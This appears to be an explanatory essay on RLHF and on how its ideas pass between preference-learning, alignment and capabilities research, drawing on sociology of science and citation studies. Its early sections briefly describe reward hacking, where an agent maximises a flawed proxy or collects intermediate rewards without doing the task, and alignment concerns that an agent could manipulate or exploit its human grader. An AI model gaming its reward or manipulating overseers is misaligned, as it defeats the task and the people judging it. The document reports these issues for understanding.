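# How ideas move between safety and capabilities research on learning from human feedback

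## What is learning from human feedback, and who studies it?

Learning from human feedback means training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, instead of on an objective written by hand. The judgements can be ratings, corrections or advice, but most often a person picks the better of two things the system has done. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and which most large AI companies have since used in some form.

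Academics working on preferences and on robots first studied learning from human feedback. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, then adopted it, and companies that build models now use it routinely. These groups share much of their mathematics and some of their authors, though they often have different goals for it.

### Why train on judgements?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets high numbers more often. The reward function is easy to write for a video game with a score, but not for most things people want done. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward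 would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to do that. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the agent may then maximise the approximation while failing at the task, which is called reward hacking.

Attempts to fix the reward can make this worse. An agent that earns a reward only when it succeeds may succeed too rarely to learn anything, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the agent can then collect these smaller rewards without ever reaching the goal.

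Showing a system what to do sometimes works, but Kaufmann and colleagues list several drawbacks. Researchers generally can't determine a person's reward function from demonstrations alone, the learner has trouble outperforming its teacher, and people often don't act the way they would want a machine to act. Some behaviour is also very hard to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Steering the robot's joints through a backflip by hand would be very difficult, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like one.

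An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade in full. Researchers instead collect a modest number of human judgements, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use its predictions to grade the rest. In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks, and the contractors saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

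Language models have a form of the same problem. Pretraining teaches a model to continue internet text, not to answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a large pretrained model is given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. No one has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers is more helpful.

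### RLHF, step by step

The recipe that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team, at OpenAI, turned the pretrained language model GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT.

**Demonstrations.** The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The dataset covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

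**Comparisons.** Next, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36. This dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

**The reward model.** The engineers took a fine-tuned model, removed the layer that produces words, and had it output a single number instead. To get from "this person preferred answer A" to a number for each answer, they needed an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952:

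$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two options, A and B, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then $P(A \succ B) = e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$, or a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Equal scores give 50%, and a 3-point lead for A gives about 95%.

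Training applies the formula in reverse: the choices are known, and the engineers want the scores. For each pair they compute a loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. If the model currently scores two answers at 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person picked the first and 1.31 when the person picked the second. Training changes $\theta$ to bring the average loss down.

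Real people fit the formula only roughly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%, which is about as well as one contractor's choices predict another's.

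**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to raise future scores. The 31,000 prompts used here needed no human labels. What the algorithm maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

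Here $\pi$ is the model in training (the "policy"), and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The starting model, which stays fixed, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from $D$ and answers from $\pi$. As before, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The engineers choose the positive number $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

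Suppose an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer's score falls by 0.23. Engineers call this term the KL penalty because the average of the log ratio over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. They need the penalty because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of answers people compared. Its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those, and an optimiser with no penalty will tend to find high-scoring text that reads badly.

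Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(x)]$, where $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$ is the original pretraining text and $\gamma$ is another weight. This term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Without it, performance dropped on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Raising $\beta$ did not fully reverse the drop.

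### How models are trained on feedback in 2026

Recipes have grown a good deal since then, and many teams now skip the reward model. They instead use direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the language model directly on the pairs while aiming at the same objective.

A language model, rather than a person, often does the comparing. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. The term for this, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, comes from Anthropic's work on constitutional AI, in which a model picks whichever of two answers better follows a principle from a written list. Companies still regard good human data as a serious advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisier than AI judgements but less biased.

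The larger shift is towards verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem, a short program compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs unit tests. These checks need no learned reward model, and many teams also drop the KL penalty because the checks are harder to exploit than a learned score. When no program can check the answer but a good answer has identifiable features, teams write a rubric for each prompt and have a language model grade against it.

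Several companies now start with supervised fine-tuning, use heavy reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for areas like mathematics or coding, and then merge the specialists into one student model. The student writes answers, and the companies train it to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each word. Kimi K3's developers used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4's used more than ten. Labs are far from agreeing on this approach, and human preferences are now one of several ingredients in training.

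### Three groups

*Preference-learning research* is the academic work on inferring what people want from their comparisons, choices or demonstrations. It includes much of robotics and of interactive reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn while interacting with a person. Researchers typically study how to choose the next question so that they need only a few answers, and how to model the mistakes people make. Kaufmann and colleagues are fairly typical of the field in that their survey concentrates on control tasks, and they state that language models are not its main subject. The work appears at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and at specialist meetings such as the Conference on Robot Learning.

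*Alignment research* is part of the wider field of AI safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe it as work on hazards inside the AI system, such as dishonesty, power-seeking or dangerous goals (others use "alignment" differently). Alignment researchers who study human feedback mostly ask where it fails. For example, they ask whether an agent might learn to manipulate the person who grades it or exploit errors in that person's judgement, and whether a method that works on today's models will still work on systems more able than their overseers. They also publish at the machine-learning conferences, as well as in company reports and on the Alignment Forum, a website where much of the argument happens in posts and comments.

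*Capabilities research* is meant to make AI systems more able or more useful. Researchers want higher accuracy, better reasoning or a product that customers like, and they worry about keeping large reinforcement learning runs stable or choosing the right training problems. Many teams discard problems that the model always solves or never solves, because it learns nothing from them. Researchers publish at machine-learning and language-processing conferences and in the technical reports that accompany new models, but some results are never published. Lambert notes that developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, which limits what outsiders can learn about this group.

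Plenty of work belongs to more than one of these groups, and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues belongs to all three. Three of its six authors came from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. In the introduction, they cite well-known warnings about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and present their method as a step towards addressing them. They also make a capabilities argument there, writing that escaping the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as preference-learning papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. Later writers cite them as the founders of RLHF, but they used the older academic name, preference-based reinforcement learning.

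### Motive, method and effect

Much of the confusion over labels clears up if we separate a paper's motive (why the researchers did the work), method (what they did), and effect (what changed because of it). A paper can be "safety" by one of these criteria and "capabilities" by another.

InstructGPT had an alignment motive, but its method was less distinctive. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project and hoped to find methods that would carry over to future systems. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues grant that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them. They say their purpose was different, since companies usually want good performance on their own use case and the team wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. That may well be true, but a reader could not detect this difference in motive from the code alone.

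Training InstructGPT on human feedback had mixed effects. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took under 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. These results would have appealed to anyone who cared only about selling a better product. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%, a gain in both safety and usefulness. The models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic, because they had become better at following instructions. The team had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training.

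Hendrycks and Mazeika think this kind of side effect is predictable. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model towards users' preferences can make it more capable in general. They call this gain in capability a capabilities externality and want safety researchers to measure it and report it alongside their safety results.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) computed a general capabilities score for each of 26 chat models from 12 standard tests, then measured how closely other benchmarks tracked that score. The correlation was 62% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, and 79% for MT-Bench, where a language model replaces the human judge. Ordinary capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these two "alignment" benchmarks seem to measure much the same thing as capabilities benchmarks. This is strong evidence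 against using either one as a measure of safety. It is weaker evidence about RLHF itself, because the comparison is across different models, and a bigger model can win more votes without any change in how its makers used feedback.

Researchers disagree about which of the three should decide the label. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a view, common among safety researchers, that safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. InstructGPT easily meets that standard. Ren and colleagues would reserve the term for research goals that can be measurably separated from general progress in capabilities, and much of InstructGPT fails that test. Capabilities research can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, which has made models more robust and easier to monitor as well as more accurate.

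## How do sociologists of science explain exchange between research groups?

OpenAI's alignment team and an ordinary product team could have run the same training code for different reasons. Sociologists of science have studied this kind of situation for decades, usually in fields far from AI. Six of their concepts are relevant to human feedback, and each implies something we could look for in the record. Some of these concepts are incompatible when applied to the same idea at the same time.

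### Boundary objects: a museum in Berkeley

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, asked how the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley worked when the people it depended on had such different aims. Annie Alexander founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell to direct it. Grinnell was building a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Alexander had little interest in the theory and wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. The trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained in a letter that they kept breaking the animals' skulls. Amateur naturalists liked the expeditions and hoped to help conservation.

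Standard methods helped Grinnell and his collectors work together. He gave them strict but simple rules for preserving and labelling specimens. A collector had to write down the habitat and the time of capture, but did not need to know any evolutionary biology. The rules covered how to do the work but not the reasons for it, so differences over those reasons rarely got in the way.

Star and Griesemer called the other part boundary objects. These are things that several groups use together, flexible enough for each group to adapt and stable enough that everyone still recognises them. California itself was one. The amateurs' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps had the same outline but showed ecological "life zones". Star and Griesemer list four types:

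- repositories, such as the specimen collection, from which each group takes what it needs;
- ideal types, such as "species", which are vague enough to fit many cases and describe no single specimen exactly;
- coincident boundaries, such as the outline of California, which have different contents for different groups;
- standardized forms, such as the ones collectors filled in.

At least three of these have fairly obvious counterparts in RLHF. A preference dataset is a repository, "what people prefer" is an ideal type, and a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer is a standardized form. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT were in much the same position as Grinnell's collectors, because they could follow the instructions without having a view about alignment.

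If this description is right, alignment and capabilities researchers should use the same datasets and reward models but disagree about what these represent. The description is wrong if both groups mean the same thing by a reward model, since it would then be just a shared tool. It is also wrong if each group changes a dataset or reward model so much that the other can no longer use it.

A boundary object needs more than groups that disagree about its meaning. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that most people who used the concept had kept only the flexible interpretation. They had dropped the working arrangements around the object and the way groups go back and forth between a loose common version and their own tailored ones. To call a preference dataset a boundary object, we would want to see an alignment team adapt the public version for its own experiments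 and then go on sharing the public version with everyone else.

Star and Griesemer note that a group can also impose its own representation on the others. When outside researchers adopt a company's data format because they have no alternative, this is closer to imposition than to the cooperation at the museum.

### Trading zones: radar and particle physics

Peter Galison's 1997 book *Image and Logic* is a history of the instruments of particle physics. The theorists, experimenters and instrument builders it describes had different training and different ideas of what made a result convincing, but they had to work together. One of Galison's main examples is the wartime Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where physicists and engineers developed radar.

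Galison compared research groups to peoples who trade without sharing a language or agreeing on what the goods mean. Such traders often develop a pidgin, a simplified language that covers the trade and little else. If contact continues, the pidgin can grow into a creole, a full language that children learn as their own. Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, stress the importance of repeated contact in this account, since one exchange would not produce a language.

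"Reward", "policy" and "KL penalty" might be the pidgin of human feedback research. Someone who worries about deceptive AI and someone who wants a better coding assistant can have a productive conversation about whether the KL penalty is too low. For this to be a trading zone in Galison's sense, the two would have to meet regularly, in joint teams or at workshops, and go on disagreeing about larger matters. If capabilities researchers only read the papers and never talked to safety researchers, "trading zone" is the wrong name for it. The museum needed less conversation, because trappers could supply specimens without discussing evolution with Grinnell.

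Kruse and Silvast point out that neither concept explains what happens to knowledge after an exchange. Galison concentrates on the moment of exchange, while a boundary object brings groups together without necessarily moving knowledge between them. Kruse and Silvast prefer to study "alignment work" (no relation to AI alignment), the continuing effort of moving knowledge between groups that stay different, such as crime scene technicians and forensic scientists. Their criticism matters for RLHF because a capabilities team could adopt the KL penalty and treat it as a setting that keeps training stable, without the original worry about errors in the reward model. Someone who studied only the exchange would miss that change.

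### Standardized packages: cancer genes

By the 1980s many cancer laboratories had turned to oncogenes, genes that can help make a cell cancerous. In a 1992 essay, *Crafting Science*, Joan Fujimura explained this shift with the idea of a standardized package, which combined a theory with a set of tools. The theory was that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer when altered, and the tools were new techniques for cutting, copying and recombining DNA. A laboratory that learned the techniques had a supply of manageable projects and could easily compare its results with those of other laboratories.

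Fujimura thought that boundary objects were too loose to explain why so many laboratories ended up doing similar experiments and accepting the same facts, since each group can understand such an object in its own way. A package leaves less room for interpretation because its tools restrict what people can do.

RLHF looks like a good candidate because it combines a theory, the Bradley–Terry model, with code and a three-step procedure. If so, we should expect its software and recipes to spread faster than its original aims. New users would copy the default value of $\beta$ and cite a tutorial, but few would mention the problem of supervising systems more able than their overseers.

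This explanation would be much less plausible if teams could make RLHF work only after hiring people who had already done it, because the knowledge would then be mostly in the people. It would also be much less plausible if the alignment aims had spread as widely and as early as the code.

Anyone tracing the package's spread also needs to say in advance what it contains. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards drops both. The package has spread everywhere if all of these methods count as RLHF, but it peaked some time ago if only methods with all three steps do.

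### Obliteration by incorporation: the missing citation

In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Robert Merton described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source, and eventually many no longer know it. Engineers who take a derivative, for example, don't cite Newton or Leibniz. Merton offered this as a general observation about how science accumulates and didn't base it on a particular case. He also described a related pattern in which readers credit an idea to whichever recent author they learned it from.

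Merton's idea leads us to expect that as more papers use a method, a smaller share of them will cite its original source. A steady share would count against the idea. A simple count of citations can hide the decline. Suppose that 1,000 papers use RLHF in one year and 600 of them cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. A few years later, 10,000 papers use it and 2,000 cite the 2017 paper. Annual citations have more than tripled, but the share of papers that cite it has fallen from 60% to 20%.

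Even a falling share can have more than one explanation. Authors may now credit a later paper, InstructGPT, or they may have changed methods and have no reason to cite the older one. Someone has to read the papers to tell which happened. Paper counts also miss use in companies' unpublished work.

### Structural holes: managers with good ideas

Ronald Burt developed the idea of a structural hole, a gap between two groups that have little contact, in a 1992 book of that name. People in the same group tend to hear the same things and think alike. A broker, who has contacts in both groups, sees options that neither group sees and can carry them across.

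In a 2004 paper, *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked them for ideas to improve the business and had senior managers rate the answers. Managers whose contacts bridged gaps between groups were more likely to offer an idea, and senior managers tended to rate their ideas higher. It is less certain that the contacts led to the ideas, since a manager with good ideas may also attract contacts from other departments.

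If brokerage explains how ideas about human feedback spread, a small number of people or papers should account for much of the exchange. A method should also appear in a group soon after someone with ties elsewhere joins it or starts collaborating with it. The 2017 paper is an obvious candidate for a broker because it had authors at two companies and its algorithm was based on academic preference-learning work. If capabilities teams picked up the same method from many unconnected places, or directly from public code, brokers mattered much less.

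Burt's idea also requires an actual gap between groups, because there is nothing to broker between groups that are already well connected. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats safety and ethics as research silos that often share terms but differ in motivation. Whether a similar gap separates alignment research from preference-learning or capabilities research is an empirical question.

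### Boundary-work: what counts as science

John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer, gave two different accounts of science. He stressed that it was useful and rested on evidence when the rival was religion, but that it was theoretical and worth doing whether or not it was useful when the rivals were engineers and mechanics. Tyndall is the first case in Thomas Gieryn's 1983 paper on "boundary-work". Gieryn argued that scientists draw the line around science in different places depending on whom they are competing with, in order to extend their authority, shut out rivals or protect their independence.

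(Despite the name, boundary-work has little to do with boundary objects. A boundary object helps people cooperate across a line, and boundary-work is the effort to draw one.)

Arguments over whether RLHF is "really" safety research, such as Ren and colleagues' case for a narrower definition, are the natural place to look for the line between safety and capabilities research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field. There is also a line between safety research and universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

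None of this proves boundary-work, because an honest disagreement about a definition would look the same in print. For Gieryn's account to apply, the definition must change with the audience. For example, a company might describe one training run as alignment when it writes for regulators and as product improvement when it writes for customers. The account does not fit researchers who apply the same criterion to their own work and their rivals', even when this costs them funding.

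### Which of these can be true together?

Trading zones and obliteration conflict most sharply, because a trading zone lasts only while the groups remain different, whereas an obliterated idea is common knowledge that no group has to trade for. Galison's creole lies somewhere in between. Students can now learn RLHF from a textbook as an ordinary part of machine learning, and they learn the language of rewards and policies as a first language, as children learn a creole.

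Packages and brokers are also competing explanations. Anyone can use a package that comes as working code, so the more complete the package, the less a group needs a well-connected colleague. Boundary-work can continue even when two groups run identical code, because they might still insist, for reasons of funding or reputation, that they belong to different fields.

These concepts can be arranged in a sequence: a few brokers carry the method across, the groups trade for a while, someone packages the result, and later users forget where it came from. This is plausible, but it explains something only if the order matters. It implies that direct contact came before easy-to-use code, and that easy-to-use code came before the drop in citation. If capabilities teams adopted RLHF in large numbers before there was much contact or any convenient software, the sequence is wrong.

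Different parts of RLHF may also have had different histories. People could easily have absorbed the Bradley–Terry formula completely while worries about human error stayed within the alignment community, so it is better to test the concepts on one component at a time.

### What have sociologists found about AI safety?

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday in 2024. The term "epistemic culture" comes from Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared laboratories in molecular biology and high-energy physics and found that each field has its own ways of producing knowledge and deciding what to trust. Ahmed and colleagues studied how AI safety does this by looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

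In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed explains that her group started with funding. They first looked at the Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was later disgraced. They also studied 80,000 Hours, a careers site connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed also interviewed people in the community and found most of them very earnest.

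Ahmed and colleagues mainly argue that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Members post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly. Career advice and prizes bring in new people, who then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations. The paper opens with an imagined student who follows this path, ends up building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. In Burt's terms this student is a broker, and the community has an infrastructure for producing more brokers.

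The community has no clear boundary. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take time off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed also said that forum users sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. If that is common, published papers and their acknowledgements will understate the community's reach.

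*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) praises Ahmed and colleagues' rich description but objects that they propose no minimum standards for research. This seems a little unfair, since they set out only to describe a community. Generalization is a more serious worry. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were having trouble getting published. Earlier reviewers had called some of these papers too negative or too sweeping about the people they described. Burrell and Metcalf thought the reviewers were resisting criticism of their own community, and had the contributors review one another's work.

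The editors may be right about the reviewers, but the worry about sweeping claims is partly justified here. A study that starts from a funder devoted to effective altruism will find many effective altruists, and it would probably miss an engineer who tunes reward models and never reads the forums. The paper is good evidence that this community exists and recruits effectively, but it is weak evidence of how much of safety research the community accounts for.

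Anna Thieser, Jack LaViolette and Gil Eyal, sociologists at Columbia University, see something much less unified. They presented *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* at the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026. It combines three studies:

- They analysed technical safety experiments to see how researchers make speculative dangers tangible, for example by building a small version of the danger or by showing that a bad behaviour can occur at all.
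- They mapped who collaborates with whom, and found that individuals with mixed credentials connect universities to companies.
- They read job advertisements to see how organizations describe safety work when nobody is quite sure what it consists of.

Thieser and colleagues conclude that AI safety is a "space between fields". In Pierre Bourdieu's sociology, a field is an area of life with its own rules and its own kind of prestige, such as academia or business. They think the contradictions in AI safety are useful, although outsiders often take them as a sign that it is immature or dishonest. The contradictions let universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange things without settling whose rules apply, an arrangement the sociologists call a trading zone. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post about the collaboration data by two of the same sociologists, lists the goods exchanged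 as knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy.

These two pictures can be reconciled. Ahmed and colleagues began with a funder and its community, while Thieser and colleagues drew their network from published papers, so a committed core could well exist inside a looser zone. The label "trading zone" needs more evidence than a network can provide. Coauthorship shows that people from a university and a company worked together, but not whether they understood the work differently, and Galison's concept isn't needed unless they did.

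We learn little about human feedback from either study. In the interview with Hendrix, Ahmed wonders why the industry went so far with RLHF and what happened to the expert systems of the 1980s, but does not pursue the question. The group's second project is closer to the subject. It examines the working practices of people in AI alignment, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. On Overthink, Ahmed describes asking them what they do every day and how they know they are making progress.

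The map by Thieser and colleagues has a different gap. Its traders are types of institution, while the exchange in human feedback runs between preference-learning, alignment and capabilities research, often within one institution. When a reader of their post asked for a similar map of capabilities research, they replied that they were considering one as a comparison. They had also left out citations, because a citation is harder to interpret than a coauthorship. Their map counts a joint safety paper by Berkeley and OpenAI as a crossing between sectors, but it would not show OpenAI's alignment team passing a training method to the company's product team.

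## What do publication, citation and coauthorship records show?

Several teams have tried to map AI safety research by counting papers, tracing citations or recording who writes with whom. Few of them were studying learning from human feedback specifically, so most of their results bear on it only indirectly.

A publication count measures how much people write about a topic. For example, plotting the number of abstracts in a database that mention "RLHF" each year can show that more people are writing about RLHF, but not who they are or where they learned about it.

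Citations suggest which way an idea moved. If an alignment paper cites a robotics paper, the idea presumably came from robotics. But researchers also cite papers to criticise them, to fill in background or because everyone else does, and they often cite nobody for a well-known idea. Coauthorship is better evidence of contact, since two people who write a paper together have almost certainly discussed it. However, it doesn't show which way ideas moved, and it misses everyone who learned something by reading.

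### How much citation would we expect by chance?

Suppose that group A has written 100 papers and group B 900, and that A's papers contain 1,000 citations to work by the two groups. If A's authors picked papers at random, 900 of those citations would go to B, because B wrote 90% of the papers. In fact only 300 do. The ratio of observed to expected citations is 300/900, or one third. A's other 700 citations go to its own papers, where chance predicts 100, so A cites itself at seven times the chance rate. In general,

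$$R_{A\to B}=\frac{C_{A\to B}}{C_A\times N_B/N}$$

Here $C_{A\to B}$ is the number of citations from A to B, $C_A$ is the total number of citations A makes, $N_B$ is the number of papers in B, and $N$ is the number of papers in the two groups combined.

Without this correction, differences in size can be very misleading. Suppose B's papers contain 9,000 citations and 300 of them go to A, when 900 would be expected by chance. The ratio of actual to expected citations is one third, the same as for A. The raw percentages would make B look far more closed, because only about 3% of B's citations go to A, while 30% of A's go to B.

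The ratio also depends on the baseline. B's papers might be newer than A's, or more obscure, and attract only 60% of all citations. On that baseline, we would expect 600 of A's citations to go to B, and the ratio would rise to one half. We can use B's share of papers to test whether A neglects B's work, or B's share of citations to test whether A neglects it more than researchers in general do.

A ratio of one third is fairly ordinary for neighbouring fields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives such ratios for five subfields between 2000 and 2024. Researchers in computer vision, language processing and information retrieval cited their own subfields at about 5.3, 4.6 and 4.4 times the chance rate. Researchers in language processing and information retrieval, which both deal with text, cited each other at a little over half the chance rate. For a subfield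 labelled simply "AI", the ratios with the other four were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. By this comparison, alignment and preference-learning researchers would be unusually isolated only if they cited each other at less than about a fifth of the chance rate.

### Where does reward learning sit on the map?

The closest thing to a citation map of learning from human feedback is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and Acharya used the centre's Map of Science, which groups papers by how they cite one another, to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They defined reward learning as methods that let a system infer its reward function, especially from a person, so that a designer doesn't have to specify it.

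Their search terms for reward learning included "human feedback", "imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning", which means working out from someone's behaviour what reward that person might be pursuing. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used a term from their lists and at least half the papers were about AI. Reading titles cut these to 13. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters survived, and three of them concerned reward learning:

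- 2,252 papers on robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly by imitating demonstrations;
- 1,352 papers on inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations and other ways for people and robots to interact;
- 435 papers on how people can help to train robots, for example by teaching them or giving feedback.

All three clusters originated in robotics. The most cited work in them is a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration by Brenna Argall and colleagues. The next most cited are two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) and by Ng and Stuart Russell (2000). Toner and Acharya thought reward learning a more "awkward fit" with AI safety than their other two topics. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it out of concern about badly specified goals, but much of the work seemed to be done for other reasons,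 such as making robots more responsive to their users.

The share of this work that is reward-learning research is uncertain, because two tables in the brief give different figures. For the three clusters, in the order above, the share of relevant papers is 68%, 81% and 62% in the main text and 68%, 56% and 59% in the appendix. The margin of error of ten percentage points could explain the 3-point difference for the last cluster but not the 25-point difference for the middle one, which contains the human feedback papers. The clusters contain about 2,900 relevant papers by the first table and about 2,500 by the second. Every share is above the 40% threshold, so both tables support the same choice of clusters.

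The appendix also describes a cluster of 1,268 publications that Toner and Acharya came across by accident. It contains *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that turned worries about advanced AI into technical problems, including reward hacking. The cluster also contains Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and other writing about the future of AI. In 2021, then, the best-known agenda for technical alignment research was not in any of the clusters of academic work on learning rewards from people.

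This is decent evidence of a gap, but it may leave out the most interesting papers. Toner and Acharya warn that reward-learning research that uses deep reinforcement learning may have ended up in a general deep reinforcement learning cluster, which they would have excluded. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues is that kind of research. The brief also gives no count of citations between clusters, so we can't work out a ratio, and the map predates ChatGPT.

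The two literatures look closer when their texts are compared. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. They used a language model to turn each text's title and abstract (or opening paragraphs) into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups, which the researchers named afterwards based on who wrote in each and which words recurred.

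They called one group "agent alignment", which covers systems that act in an environment, usually after reinforcement learning. Its most prolific authors were Sergey Levine (55 papers), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) and Stuart Russell (23), and the first three are best known for work on robots. Abbeel and Russell also coauthored the early inverse reinforcement learning papers that Toner and Acharya found near the top of their clusters. Another group, "value alignment", was about understanding human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them. Its leading authors included Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano. So in 2022 both groups were writing about what people want from machines, but agent alignment work appeared mostly in preprints and value alignment work mostly on the Alignment Forum. Christiano was among the five most prolific authors both in value alignment and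 in a group about language models, so he looks like one of Burt's brokers.

However, this map partly reflects how Kirchner and colleagues chose the papers. They began with bibliographies of alignment literature, so Levine appears because someone interested in alignment thought his papers were relevant, whether or not he agreed. The map is therefore better evidence that alignment researchers were reading the robotics literature than that roboticists were reading the alignment literature.

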